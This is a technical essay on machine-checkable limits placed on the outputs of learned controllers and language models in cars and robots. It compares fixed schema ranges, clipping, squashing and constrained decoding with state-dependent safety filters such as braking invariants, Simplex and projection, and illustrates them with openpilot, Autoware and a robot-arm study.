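# Machine-checkable limits on the outputs of learned controllers in safety-critical systems

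## Learned controllers and the limits placed on their outputs

A learned controller is a control function that engineers fit to data or to a reward signal instead of writing it by hand. The standard example is a neural network that steers and brakes a car. Similar networks fly aircraft and move robots, and language models have begun to operate laboratory instruments. Nobody can tell from a network's weights what it will do in every situation, and a wrong output can kill someone. A common precaution is a machine-checkable limit, which is a condition precise enough for ordinary software to test every output against it and block or correct any that fail. The simplest limit is a minimum and a maximum for one number. More demanding limits depend on the vehicle's speed and what is in front of it.

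Engineers disagree about how much safety limits on a learned controller's outputs add. Much of the disagreement is about where in the machine the limit is applied and what information it uses.

### The control loop

A controller runs in a loop. Sensors measure the state of the vehicle and its surroundings, the controller computes a command, the actuators (motor, brakes, steering) carry it out, and the sensors measure again. Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, write the loop as two equations:

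xₖ₊₁ = f(xₖ, uₖ, wₖ)

uₖ = π(xₖ, rₖ)

Here xₖ is the state at step k (position, speed, heading), uₖ is the command, and wₖ is a disturbance such as a gust of wind. The function f represents the physics and gives the next state. The function π is the controller, also called the policy, and rₖ is a reference for it to follow, such as a target speed. In a learned controller, π is typically a neural network. The action space is the set of all values of u that π can issue. In practice, π and any software that checks its commands often receive sensor readings instead of the true state.

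Designers add their requirements as a third expression, g(xₖ, uₖ) ≤ 0, which forbids some combinations of state and command. Training alone does not guarantee that π satisfies this constraint. In model-free reinforcement learning, a network improves by trial and error against a reward, without a model of the physics. Schoellig and colleagues list the guarantees for this method as "none intrinsic" in their table of learning methods, so any guarantee has to be added separately.

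*/control/command/control_cmd*, the command message specification for the open-source driving system Autoware, sets a rate of 33 messages a second. The default settings assume that the steering takes 0.24 seconds to start responding, so the controller corrects its command several times before the wheels start to respond to the first one. If the messages come too infrequently for the current speed, the vehicle makes an emergency stop.

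The worked example is a slower and simpler car, travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle 60 m ahead. Every 0.5 seconds, its controller outputs a single number, the acceleration, which must be between −3.5 m/s² (braking) and +2 m/s² (speeding up). These bounds are similar to those used in driver-assistance software. The half-second interval is unrealistically long, but it keeps the steps few enough to follow by hand.

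### What comes out of the controller

The example car's controller emits an actuator command directly. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025), a survey, generally represents such a command as a vector of steering angle, throttle and brake, each between bounds that the hardware sets. Software can check the three numbers against their bounds almost instantly, but this check can't determine whether the command suits the situation. A throttle value that is safe on an empty road can cause a crash ten metres behind a lorry. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, grant that direct commands need the least processing after the network but call them "difficult to constrain and interpret".

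One survey finds that research on end-to-end driving, where one trained system covers everything from sensor data to driving, has mostly moved to planned trajectories. The network outputs where the car should be over the next few seconds, and a separate tracking controller turns that into steering and throttle. Software can then test whether the planned path would take the car outside the drivable area, bring it into collision with another road user or require uncomfortably hard braking. Some benchmarks accept only trajectories. *Addressing the Waypoint-Action Gap in End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Vehicle Motion Models* (2026) works around this restriction by using a model of the vehicle's motion to convert steering, throttle and brake values into the trajectory they would produce. A checker could test direct commands in the same way, but it would need a motion model. Checking a trajectory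 is not enough to ensure safety, however, because the tracking controller may fail to keep the car on it.

A learned controller can also leave the driving to a conventional one and merely adjust its settings: gains, set speeds or cost weights. Zarrouki, Thobani and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via MPC Solver-Gradient Guidance for Weights-varying MPC*, do this for simulated full-size racing cars. The conventional part is model predictive control (MPC), which at every step plans a short stretch ahead under explicit constraints, carries out the first command of the plan and then plans afresh. The network supplies the weights that trade off aims such as accurate tracking against control effort. Its raw output q can be any number, and the last layer squeezes it into a fixed interval:

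θ = ½(θmax − θmin) · tanh(q) + ½(θmax + θmin)

Tanh always lies between −1 and 1, so the weight θ always lies between θmin and θmax, and no separate check is needed to reject weights outside that interval. The MPC's motion model and constraints stay as the engineers wrote them.

*Differentiable Reinforcement Learning for Path Tracking by an Agile Fish-Like Robot* (2026) bounds the gains of a simple feedback controller in the same way, keeping the steering gains between 0 and 1. It still puts a rate limiter after the controller, because bounded gains alone do not stop the steering command from changing faster than the actuator can follow.

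Other designs let the learned component change the safety settings themselves. In *SRL-MPC* (2026), a network adjusts, among other settings, the margin that a robot keeps from the agents around it. In *Enhancing Autonomous Driving Systems with On-Board Deployed Large Language Models* (2025), a language model rewrites the MPC's cost and constraint parameters from spoken-style instructions. When instructed to drive the track in reverse at 1 m/s, it set both the minimum and maximum velocity to −1. Such a parameter is itself a limit, so whoever bounds it has to work out how the conventional controller behaves at every permitted setting.

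The remaining case is a structured call from a language model, a message with named fields that another program executes. A schema is a machine-readable statement of which fields, types and values the message may contain, and software can apply it while the model writes or afterward. *Bridging Large-Model Reasoning and Real-Time Control via Agentic Fast-Slow Planning* (2026) confines the model to a short list of directives such as LEFT, RIGHT and KEEP, plus a driving style that stands for a reference speed. A conventional planner does the rest. The paper's reason is that taking trajectories or controller parameters directly from a language model is impractical because of precision, safety and timing. The on-board experiment of 2025 is a partial counterexample for parameters, since with two small local models the controller's adaptation to instructions improved by 45 and 52 percent over its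 default settings.

In *Schema-Bound LLM Control of Scientific Instrumentation through Model Context Protocol Skills*, dos Reis and Dravid (2026) found that language models used to control an electron microscope reliably produce well-formed calls with absurd values, such as a stage tilt of 95° or a negative exposure time. Their server checks every call against a schema of physical bounds (tilt between −80° and +80°, exposure between 0.001 and 60 seconds). If a value is out of bounds, the server returns an error naming the field and does not pass the call to the microscope, which was simulated in their tests. They describe the result as "bounded execution at the tool boundary, not safety". The schema accepts a tilt of 70° even if that tilt is unsuitable for the specimen.

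### What the checker needs to know

Limits differ more in the information they require than in their mathematics. The table lists them from least to most information required, using the example car as an illustration.

| Limit on | What the checker needs | For the example car |
|---|---|---|
| Type | The message | The acceleration is a number |
| Fixed range | The message and two constants | It lies between −3.5 and +2 m/s² |
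| Relation between fields | The whole message | If the message also holds a target speed, the two agree |
| Rate of change | The previous command and the time since | It differs from the last command by no more than a set amount |
| Current state | Measured speed, distance to the obstacle | Speeding up is permitted only if enough road remains |
| Predicted trajectory | A motion model and a forecast of the surroundings | The path over the next few seconds stays clear of the obstacle |

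A fixed limit is the same in every situation, while software recomputes a state-dependent limit from the current state of the vehicle and its surroundings.

Autoware's software has examples of nearly all these kinds of limits. Autoware's *ackermann kinematic model* gives the command message fields for steering angle, velocity, acceleration and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes), each a 32-bit floating-point number. The type alone would allow an acceleration of a billion metres per second squared, but a fixed range would exclude it. The vehicle side of Autoware clamps a value beyond the physical limit to the maximum, whereas dos Reis and Dravid's server would reject the whole call. Even when every field is in range, the values can be inconsistent with each other. The specification requires velocity, acceleration and jerk to be consistent, but if they are not, which of them takes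 priority depends on the vehicle, so two cars could respond differently to the same message.

Checking a rate limit requires remembering the last command. comma.ai, the company behind the driver-assistance system openpilot, explains in *Safety* that it uses rate limits so that the car cannot change its path too quickly for the driver to react. Under the sideways limits, the car takes 0.9 seconds of maximum actuation to move one metre off its line. This protection depends on the driver paying attention, which cannot be checked from the messages. openpilot also has a simple state-dependent limit, under which the same message may be allowed or blocked depending on what the driver has just done. *Understanding the openpilot Safety Model* describes a small separate computer between the driving software and the car that lets control messages through only while cruise control is on, and blocks them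 as soon as the driver touches the brake pedal.

Limits on a controller's output can depend on more or less of the system's state. Autoware's *vehicle_cmd_gate*, the last check before commands reach the vehicle, interpolates its limits on acceleration, jerk and steering from a table of speeds. It also limits how far the commanded steering angle can differ from the current one. These limits depend on the car's own motion but not on obstacles. *Formal Verification of End-to-End Learning in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Fulton, Hunt and colleagues, 2019) describes a limit that also depends on the car's surroundings, using the example of a car approaching a stop sign. The car may always brake, but it may accelerate only if it could accelerate fully until the next command and still stop before the sign. This condition prevents the car from overrunning the sign, a harm that a fixed range of outputs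 does not address. However, it requires the sign's position, which no sensor on the car reports directly. Another program has to extract the position from camera images, and that program may well be a neural network too.

Moving down the table, a limit can rule out more of the things people fear, and more of its inputs can be wrong.

### Every output, or the situations tried

A checked limit and a test result have different logical forms. For the fixed range of the example car, the checked limit reads:

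*For every state x and every command u: if the checker passes u, then −3.5 ≤ u ≤ +2.*

The controller π does not appear in this sentence. Provided the checker works, the sentence is true of a well-trained network, a badly trained one and a random-number generator, and it stays true after the next software update. A test result reads:

*In situations s₁ to s_N, the car with controller π did not crash.*

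This sentence is about one controller, π, and a finite list of situations. Extending it to a new situation requires a statistical argument about how well the list represents situations on the road. Extending it to a slightly modified controller requires another argument, and Fulton and colleagues think that under a purely statistical approach, even a small modification has to trigger complete recertification.

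The universal claim is about a number, while the test result is about a crash, so being universal does not make the claim stronger. The test also includes the effects of the tyres, the sensors and other drivers' behaviour without anybody having to write equations for them. A universal claim about crashes requires more premises. For example, under Fulton and colleagues' formula for the stop sign, the car does not pass the sign, however many choices the controller makes and however much time goes by. The proof relies on a set of equations for how the car moves, a known braking force and a starting speed low enough for the distance, and it covers every car that fits those premises but no others.

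A proof about the network itself shows that the output π(x) has some property for every input x in a region R. Unlike the fixed range, this guarantee applies only to one particular network and no longer holds after the network is retrained.

### Where the views part

Supporters of fixed limits want to write a few bounds into the command schema, where any engineer can read them and a faulty sensor cannot change them. Supporters of state-dependent limits want a safety filter, software between the controller and actuators that passes, corrects or replaces each command based on the current situation. *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026) describes such filters as the typical way to enforce hard guarantees, whereas methods that only encourage safety during training usually provide it only on average or once learning has converged.

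Network verification aims to prove, before deployment, that a network's outputs satisfy a property for every input in a given region. In *Verification of Safety in Artificial Intelligence and Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2021), Kouskoulas, Genin and colleagues approach it from their earlier work on filters. Their group at Johns Hopkins had built a verified fallback, a simpler controller that takes over when a collision is imminent, but recognised that the fallback and the main controller can interfere with each other until the vehicle makes no progress. They turned to proofs about small networks, while conceding that guarantees over a continuous space of inputs are generally too difficult. Behavioural testing instead judges the controller by what it does in simulation, on test tracks and on the road. Guan and colleagues, who support this approach, give little weight to scores for resemblance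 to recorded human driving, because these scores do not measure whether a car recovers from its own mistakes.

One of the three questions that divide these camps is whether a permitted command can be harmful. The fixed range allows the example car to accelerate at +2 m/s² even with an obstacle 60 m ahead.

The usual proofs also rely on assumptions that may not hold. Fulton and colleagues, who advocate proof, list three: the system has the relevant facts about the world in symbolic form, the designer has a complete model of how every agent decides, and the equations of motion are accurate enough. They expect all three to break down in real autonomous vehicles.

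The last question is how much each kind of evidence should count. The same paper calls a purely statistical case for the safety of self-driving cars intractable, because it would take an unrealistic amount of driving. Someone who trusts testing can reply that a proof based on false equations of motion is no evidence about the car.

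## The case for fixed limits written into schemas and data models

Engineers who favour fixed limits like them because there is very little in the check to get wrong. It doesn't rely on equations of motion, which could be false, and it needs no sensors.

### What the limit guarantees

For the example car, the full guarantee comes with two conditions:

*If the checker is correct, and no command can reach the actuators except through the checker, then every acceleration command that reaches the actuators lies between −3.5 and +2 m/s².*

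Neither condition depends on the network, so the guarantee still holds after retraining. It also holds for inputs that nobody foresaw, including those an attacker has prepared. For example, a sticker on a road sign might make the network output +5 m/s², but the limit keeps that value from reaching the actuators.

An engineer can work out the physical consequences before the controller is trained. If the car carries out its commands accurately, its speed can rise by at most 1 m/s in each half-second step and fall by at most 1.75 m/s. The designer of the driver's warning chime then knows how much the car's speed can change before the driver reacts.

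Checking an output against a fixed minimum and maximum takes two comparisons, which a modern processor completes in far less than a microsecond. An auditor can read both limits in a text file and look up who last changed them, without knowing how a neural network works.

Both conditions take some care to meet. A checker written to block a command if it is below −3.5 or above 2 will pass the floating-point value "not a number", because both comparisons with it are false. A checker written to pass a command only if it is at least −3.5 and at most 2 will block it. The second condition can fail because cars accept many kinds of message. Many cars have a self-parking mode, in which the steering motor applies far more torque than lane keeping needs. A limit on the lane-keeping message does not stop a program from sending the parking message at motorway speed.

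### Writing the limit down

Several languages can express the example car's limit, but they differ in whether they can relate one field to another and in what enforces the limit.

Language models usually issue their tool calls in JSON, a text format for named fields. JSON Schema is the common standard for describing what a JSON message may contain:

```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
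    "acceleration": {"type": "number", "minimum": -3.5, "maximum": 2.0},
    "mode": {"enum": ["cruise", "stop"]}
  },
  "required": ["acceleration", "mode"],
  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

The `enum` keyword restricts a field to listed values. The `required` line is as important as the bounds, because the bounds apply only to fields that are present. Without it, an empty message would be valid. Conditional keywords can tie two fields together through constants, as in "if the mode is stop, the acceleration is at most 0". But the standard has no keyword for comparing two numbers in the same message, so it cannot express the rule that a car may not speed up when its target speed is below its current speed. Some validators offer such comparisons as their own extensions.

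The Vehicle Signal Specification (VSS) is a catalogue of the signals in a car, together with a syntax for describing them. The Connected Vehicle Systems Alliance (COVESA), an industry body, maintains it. One entry that Nguyen, Tran and colleagues (2025) reproduce in *Software Defined Vehicle Code Generation* is the washer fluid level, an 8-bit integer from 0 to 100. A manufacturer could add an entry for the example car's command:

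```yaml
Vehicle.AccelerationRequest:
  type: actuator
  datatype: float
  unit: m/s^2
  min: -3.5
  max: 2.0
  description: Requested forward acceleration
```

Each entry describes one signal, so the bounds cannot refer to another signal. They are also only a description until some program enforces them.

AUTOSAR, a partnership of carmakers and suppliers, standardises the software architecture of the control units inside cars. Its data constraints are verbose XML, but the core is again two numbers:

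```xml
<PHYS-CONSTRS>
  <LOWER-LIMIT INTERVAL-TYPE="CLOSED">-3.5</LOWER-LIMIT>
  <UPPER-LIMIT INTERVAL-TYPE="CLOSED">2.0</UPPER-LIMIT>
</PHYS-CONSTRS>
```

A separate setting determines how the software layer between components handles an out-of-range value. The layer can ignore the value, replace it with a default or saturate it at the limit. The setting can also be "none", which means no check, so an auditor has to read it as well as the bounds.

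Ada is a programming language with a long history in aircraft and railway software, and its types can carry ranges:

```ada
subtype Acceleration is Float range -3.5 .. 2.0;

type Command is record
   Speed, Target : Float;
   Accel         : Acceleration;
end record
  with Dynamic_Predicate =>
    (if Command.Target < Command.Speed then Command.Accel <= 0.0);
```

If a program tries to store 3.4 in `Accel`, a run-time check raises an error. The predicate at the end expresses the relation that JSON Schema cannot express. SPARK, a subset of Ada, comes with a tool that can prove, before the program runs, that no execution will violate the range. The proof covers hand-written code, such as the checker, and does not require analyzing the network's weights.

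The Object Constraint Language (OCL) belongs to model-driven engineering, in which engineers describe a system as a formal model of components and messages and generate code from it. OCL invariants are conditions that every instance of the model has to satisfy:

```
context AccelerationCommand
inv Range:  self.acceleration >= -3.5 and self.acceleration <= 2.0
inv Agrees: self.target < self.speed implies self.acceleration <= 0.0
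```

OCL can also relate fields of different objects. In *Automating Automotive Software Development*, Pan, Song and colleagues (2025) use it to require that each software component in a processing chain run at least as often as the one before it.

### Rejecting, clipping and squashing

None of these bounds specifies what should happen if a command falls outside it, such as when a policy trained by reinforcement learning outputs 3.4 for the example car.

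If the checker rejects the command, the car has to fall back on the previous command, a gentle braking manoeuvre, or a human driver for that step. But the engineers get an unambiguous record that the network went out of bounds.

Clipping replaces the raw output q with the nearest permitted value:

u = min(max(q, −3.5), 2)

If the controller requests an acceleration of 3.4 and the limit is +2, clipping sends the car +2, so it needs no fallback. The drawback is that clipping makes every fault look like a reasonable command. If a unit error turns 3.4 into 3,400, the car still receives +2, the strongest permitted acceleration, and nobody learns of the fault unless the software also logs it.

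Squashing builds the limit into the network's last layer, as the racing-car and fish-robot designs did for their controller settings. With the example car's bounds, the tanh formula becomes:

u = 2.75 · tanh(q) − 0.75

A raw output of 3.4 now gives 1.99 m/s². The raw output is no longer an acceleration, so an untrained network whose outputs are near zero brakes gently, at about −0.75 m/s², and holding a constant speed takes a raw output of about 0.28.

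The choice also affects training. Many methods improve a policy by calculating how the reward would change if the output changed slightly. Under clipping, moving the raw output from 3.4 to 3.3 changes nothing, so the calculation gives zero and the method has no idea which way to go. Under squashing, the slope is 2.75 · (1 − tanh² q). At q = 3.4 that is about 0.012, compared with 2.75 at q = 0. Learning is slow there but does not stop. A policy that explores by drawing q at random also needs the probability density of the command it actually sent, and squashing changes that density:

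log p(u) = log p(q) − log[2.75 · (1 − tanh² q)]

Squashing gives up some of the independence that makes fixed limits attractive, because the limit becomes part of the network's code and whoever retrains the network can remove it by accident. An external check adds so little overhead that there is not much reason to leave it out.

### Constrained decoding

A language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a few characters. At each step, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the surrounding software picks one. Constrained decoding intervenes between those two events. For an acceleration with one decimal place, it works like this:

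1. Before generation starts, software translates the schema into a grammar. Text contains digits, not quantities, so the numeric range has to become a set of digit patterns: −3.0 to −3.5, −0.0 to −2.9, 0.0 to 1.9, and 2.0.
2. During generation, the software keeps track of its position in the grammar. After the field name and the colon, the next character has to be a minus sign, 0, 1 or 2.
3. It builds a mask m over the vocabulary, with a 1 for every token that could still lead to a valid message and a 0 for the rest.
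4. It removes the masked tokens and rescales the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1: p′(t) = m(t) · p(t) / Σ m(s) · p(s).
5. It picks a token, moves to the next position and builds a new mask. After "−3.", for example, the only permitted digits are 0 to 5.

Suppose that at the second step the model gives probability 0.6 to "5", 0.3 to the minus sign and 0.1 to "1". The mask removes the "5", and rescaling leaves 0.75 for the minus sign and 0.25 for "1". The most likely output was an acceleration of five or more, which clipping would have reduced to +2. With masking, the output is negative three times out of four, because a mask only restricts the next piece of text and does not select the nearest permitted number. The result satisfies the schema but may not suit the road.

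The guarantee also covers only finished messages. If generation stops at a length limit, the text so far is valid but the message is incomplete. Some engines skip numeric bounds when they translate a schema, so their output then needs an ordinary range check.

### openpilot

The driver-assistance system openpilot applies the argument for fixed limits on public roads. Its developer, comma.ai, has gradually handed more of the driving to neural networks. According to the release notes, *openpilot 0.11*, models that use no hand-coded features such as lane lines arrived in 2021, and a learned planner replaced the hand-coded MPC in 2025. With version 0.11, the company trains the driving policy entirely inside a simulator that is itself a neural network, with 2 billion parameters trained on 2.5 million minutes of driving video, so nobody is going to audit it line by line.

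The company behind openpilot writes in *Understanding the openpilot Safety Model*, "None of openpilot's functional safety depends on the neural network". It invites users to experiment with the models and the tuning as long as they leave the firmware and the driver monitoring alone.

The firmware runs on the panda, a small separate computer between the driving software and the car's internal message network. According to comma.ai's documentation for *opendbc*, the project that contains this code, the panda transmits nothing until the software selects a safety mode. Release versions disable some modes, including one that would let every message through. In the normal modes, the firmware limits steering torque, how fast the torque may change, and acceleration.

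openpilot's driving software also keeps its own commands within limits before they get to the panda. In one published version of its code for Toyota cars, the steering command can reach 1,500 units but can rise by only 15 units per message. At 100 messages a second, going from nothing to full torque takes one second. The code for General Motors cars permits −4 m/s² of braking instead of the usual −3.5, because on a downhill slope the car may have to ask for more braking than it will get. The planner is supposed to keep the two-second average within −3.5. Even for something as plain as an acceleration limit, then, the number in the command and the motion of the car are not quite the same thing.

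openpilot steers through the messages the carmaker designed for driver assistance, so the limits the carmaker built into the steering system also apply.

Checks this simple are also easy to test. comma.ai runs unit tests for every supported car variant, requires them to execute every line of the safety code, and uses a static analyser to look for violations of MISRA C, a set of coding rules for critical software. It also plants faults in the code to see whether any test fails. In version 0.11, a new tool cut this step from 45 minutes to 30 seconds. The company also stopped testing the full range of values and now tests only those close to each threshold, since that is the only place the result of a threshold comparison can change. This shortcut, which has no equivalent for testing a driving policy, cut the time for the safety tests by 31 percent.

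The steering limits slow the car's departure from its lane but do not prevent it. At maximum actuation, openpilot needs 0.9 seconds to move the car one metre sideways, which corresponds to a constant sideways acceleration of about 2.5 m/s². A car 1.8 m wide in the middle of a 3.5 m lane has 0.85 m to spare on each side, so at that acceleration it reaches the lane marking in a little over 0.8 seconds. At 20 m/s, it travels about 17 m along the road in that time. The limits also permit further commands in the same direction, so the car can keep moving sideways until it hits something or somebody takes the wheel.

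The 0.9 seconds is therefore the time the firmware allows for the driver to react. That may be enough for a driver who is watching the road, but if the driver is asleep, the car leaves the road even though the limit holds. comma.ai acknowledges this dependence on the driver. It requires constant attention, monitors the driver with a camera, and bans modified versions of its software from its servers if they weaken that monitoring. It also states in *Safety* that an alert driver is "necessary, but not sufficient".

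The same assumption determines what should happen after the firmware blocks a command. openpilot is a Level 2 system, meaning that a human supervises at all times, and comma.ai's rule for such systems is that "doing nothing is always a safe option", because the driver keeps driving. A robotaxi has no driver, so the reason openpilot's limits work would not apply if they were copied into one.

### A robot arm behind a schema

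In *Bridging Semantics and Physics with Constrained LLMs for Safe and Trustworthy Robotic Manipulation*, Hong, Wei and Zhang (2026) put a schema between a language model and a physical robot arm that pours water, coffee beans and eggs from one container into another. The model, Claude Sonnet 4, identifies the source and target containers, and the system turns that into tool calls such as "pour into this cup". The model never specifies a position or a path. If the instruction is ambiguous, it may look up objects in the scene or ask the user, but it has no access to any tool that moves the arm.

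A server checks each call in three stages. The first checks that the required fields are present and have the right types. The second checks that the tilt angle is between zero and a set maximum and that the duration is positive. The third checks that the object in the call exists in the current scene, which goes beyond a fixed limit because the list of objects comes from a camera.

A valid call then goes to a conventional motion planner, which turns it into a series of movements and simulates them in a three-dimensional model of the scene. The arm moves only if the whole path is reachable and free of collisions in that model.

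Hong and colleagues ran ten trials per task and compared the system with two alternatives on the same robot. One was a hand-written script without a language model. The other kept the language model and all the checks, but the model set the order of actions instead of following a prepared sequence.

| Task | Full system | Script | Model chooses the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| One source | 80% | 90% | 60% |
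| Several sources | 70% | 40% | 30% |
| Several materials | 80% | 60% | 60% |
| Complex scene | 60% | 10% | 40% |
| Mean | 72.5% | 50% | 47.5% |

With ten trials per cell, most of these differences are weak evidence. Even the largest, 6 successes against 1 in the complex scene, gives a p-value of about 0.06 on Fisher's exact test.

More importantly for fixed limits, the experiment cannot show what the schema contributed, because the alternative with the language model and the two variants that Hong and colleagues built by removing parts of their system all kept schema validation. The mean fell to 25 percent without retries after a failed plan and to 40 percent without a return to a safe position between stages. These large drops show the effect of recovering from failure. The case for the schema here rests on a logical guarantee, which can be established without trials, that a call with an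 out-of-range tilt never reaches the planner.

In a separate task, putting fruit into a bowl, the arm succeeded in nine out of ten trials. In the failed trial, it hit something while reaching for the fruit because the system had misjudged the position of an object near the edge of the camera's view. The command was valid, but the collision check had tested it against an inaccurate model of the table.

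### Checking generated code before it runs

Language models also write vehicle software, and several groups check these programs against signal catalogues before installation. They do not check the commands that the programs later send.

Pavel, Zolfaghari and colleagues (2025) show the need for some check in *Hallucination in LLM-Based Code Generation*. They asked GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Codex for a program that turns off the windscreen wipers when the bonnet is open. Given a one-line prompt, all three models used VSS signals that do not exist. When the prompt included a list of 20 real signals, the models stopped inventing signals, but all three picked a similar-sounding wrong one from the list. Checking signals against the catalogue would catch every invented signal but miss the wrong ones, because they are in the catalogue.

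Listing limits in a prompt doesn't guarantee that a model's output will stay within them. Nguyen and colleagues listed 745 vehicle interfaces in a prompt, with data types and value ranges for the signals. The list, worked examples and instructions together raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score on a measure of similarity to expert-written code from 0.284 to 0.491. The list alone lowered the score slightly, to 0.264. These scores don't measure whether the generated programs respect the ranges.

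Petrovic, Zolfaghari and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Empowered Functional Safety and Security by Design in Automotive Systems*, do enforce the catalogue. A language model reads the program and lists the signals and values it uses, and a conventional validator checks that each signal exists and that its value has the right format and range. The model then summarises the program as a chain of events, and another conventional program checks their order. One rule forbids the car from accelerating after it has detected a pedestrian. They separately check the whole system's design against OCL rules. One rule limits steering commands to between −15 and +15 degrees, since larger angles might damage the group's test bench, and another caps the target speed at 30 km/h.

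The rules are exact, but a language model prepares some of their input. Over ten runs per condition, GPT-5 listed all the low-level messages and their values correctly in 90 percent of runs. Llama 3.3, which a company can run on its own computers, did so in 80 percent of runs with 20 candidate signals and 70 percent with 50. If the model misses a message, the validator doesn't check it. *AI-Based End-to-End Automotive Design and Software Development for SDVs* (Petrovic and Knoll, 2026) reports that newer local models reach 80 to 90 percent on the event-chain checks. That accuracy is useful for catching mistakes early, but it falls well short of the universal guarantee that a fixed limit offers on live commands.

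Pan and colleagues ran into an error that no such rule checked for. They had GPT-4o write an emergency braking function that brakes fully when a collision is less than one second away and partially when it is less than two. The design passed its OCL checks, and in simulation the car stopped in time behind a stationary vehicle. But the first version of the code treated every obstacle as stationary. At 20 m/s, 30 m behind a lorry doing 18 m/s, it would calculate 1.5 seconds to impact and brake, when the true figure is 15 seconds. The brake force was always between 0 and 1, so a limit on its range would not have caught the error. Pan and colleagues fixed it by specifying in the requirements how to calculate relative speed.

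It is also harder to check a program in advance if it calculates its outputs as it runs. A validator can compare the instruction "steer to 20 degrees" with the limit of 15. But if the code multiplies the distance from the lane centre by some factor, the angle depends on where the car is, so there is no number to compare until the program runs. A SPARK proof can sometimes show in advance that every possible angle is within the limit. Otherwise, the limit protects the test bench only if something also checks each steering command as the program sends it.

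## The case for limits that depend on the state of the vehicle

A fixed limit suits a test bench because the steering angle that would damage it is always the same. On the road, whether a command is dangerous depends on the car's position and speed. Engineers who favour state-dependent limits conclude that software must recalculate the permitted commands in every control cycle. This approach relies on equations of motion and sensors, but it provides a guarantee about crashes that holds for any network.

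### The braking limit

The example car is travelling at 20 m/s and is 60 m from a stationary obstacle. A natural rule is that after carrying out the next command for 0.5 seconds, the car must still be able to stop before the obstacle by braking at 3.5 m/s².

Let v be the speed, d the distance to the obstacle, T the period, b the braking and a the commanded acceleration. After one period, the speed is v + aT and the remaining distance is d − vT − ½aT². A car needs its speed squared divided by 2b to stop, so the rule is:

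(v + aT)² / (2b) ≤ d − vT − ½aT²

With the example's numbers, this becomes:

(20 + 0.5a)² / 7 ≤ 50 − 0.125a

Multiplying by 7 and collecting the terms gives:

0.25a² + 20.875a + 50 ≤ 0

The left side is zero at about −81.0 and −2.47, and negative in between. The car cannot brake harder than 3.5 m/s², so the permitted range is −3.5 ≤ a ≤ −2.47, which is less than a fifth of the fixed range. If the car instead accelerates at +2 m/s² for half a second, it is then travelling at 21 m/s, 49.75 m from the obstacle, and needs 63 m to stop. Even with full braking from then on, it hits the obstacle at 9.6 m/s (35 km/h).

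The limit changes quickly with distance. At 20 m/s, it is:

| Distance to the obstacle | Highest permitted acceleration |
|---|---|
| 73.25 m or more | +2 m/s² (the fixed limit) |
| 67.1 m | 0 |
| 60 m | −2.47 m/s² |
| 57.1 m | −3.5 m/s² |
| Less than 57.1 m | None |

The car travels 10 m per command, and only 16 m of road separate the point where any command is acceptable from the point where it is too late to intervene. The filter therefore has one or two chances to act.

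### Running out of permitted commands

For a general system, the safe input set contains every command whose possible next states all lie in a chosen set C:

U_safe(x) = { u ∈ U : f(x, u, w) ∈ C for every w ∈ W }

U is the set of commands the hardware can carry out, and W is the set of disturbances the designer allows for. The choice of C determines whether the filter works.

The obvious choice, all the states in which the car has not yet reached the obstacle, can leave the filter with no permitted command even though it has enforced its rule at every step. Suppose the network keeps outputting zero acceleration. The filter passes the command at 60 m, 50 m, 40 m, 30 m and 20 m, because half a second later the car is still short of the obstacle. At 10 m, it requires braking. Even full braking leaves the car 0.44 m from the obstacle at 18.25 m/s, where every command from −3.5 to +2 ends in a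 crash.

C must therefore be control-invariant, meaning that from every state in C, some permitted command keeps the system in C. The set of states from which the car can still stop, d ≥ v²/(2b), has this property. Under full braking, the distance to the obstacle and the stopping distance shrink by the same amount in each period, so a car that can stop now can still stop one period later. By induction, if the car starts in C and the filter passes only commands from the safe input set, the car stays in C and never hits the obstacle, whatever the network outputs. Fulton and colleagues proved their stop-sign rule by similar reasoning in differential dynamic logic, a formal language for proofs about software-controlled machines.

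This C is also the largest possible for a car that can only brake, because a crash is unavoidable from any state outside it. Under the filter's assumptions, it therefore rejects only commands that would lead to a crash. A car that can also steer around the obstacle has a larger C, which is harder to calculate.

Uncertainty makes the set of permitted commands smaller. If the distance sensor may be wrong by 1 m in either direction, the filter has to use 59 m, and the highest permitted acceleration drops from −2.47 to −2.83 m/s². If the sensor may be wrong by 3 m, the filter permits no command.

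### What to send instead

When a filter rejects a command, it has to send another in its place. In the Simplex architecture, the replacement comes from a simpler controller. Lui Sha and colleagues developed Simplex in the 1990s so that engineers could test new control software on a running system. Sha's example is the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated main flight controller and a simpler secondary one derived from the 747. A decision module passes the complex controller's commands as long as the simple controller could still recover from the next state. Only the simple controller and the decision module have to be reliable, so the complex controller can be a neural network that nobody understands. For the example car, the simple controller is full braking. If the network outputs +1 m/s² at 60 m, the module sends −3.5 m/s² instead.

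Action masking removes the forbidden commands before the controller chooses. It suits controllers that pick from a short list. If the list for the example car is −3.5, −2, 0 and +2, only −3.5 survives at 60 m, and the software sets the probability of the others to zero, much as constrained decoding does with tokens. For a continuous command, a designer can squash the output into the current range instead of the fixed one. At 60 m, the formula is:

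u = 0.515 · tanh(q) − 2.985

The network's output still partly determines how hard the car brakes, but the acceleration that a given raw output q produces now depends on the car's state.

Projection sends the nearest permitted command. With a single number, this is clipping with a moving limit, so +1 becomes −2.47. With several numbers, the filter solves a small optimisation problem:

minimise ‖u − u_net‖² subject to A(x)u ≥ c(x)

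Each row of A and c is one safety condition, recalculated from the current state. For a single condition, Wong, Xiao and Rus (2026), in *PoSafeNet*, give the answer directly:

u = u_net + Aᵀ · max(0, c − A·u_net) / ‖A‖²

Suppose a car has an obstacle ahead to its right, and its command consists of a forward acceleration and a leftward acceleration. The condition might be −3 · forward + 4 · left ≥ 2, so slowing down and moving left both help to meet it. If the network outputs (1, 0), the left side is −3, which is 5 short. The correction is 5/25 = 0.2 times (−3, 4), and the filter sends (0.4, 0.8). The car speeds up less and moves left a little. Both changes are smaller than the change in forward acceleration that a filter would need if it could only brake.

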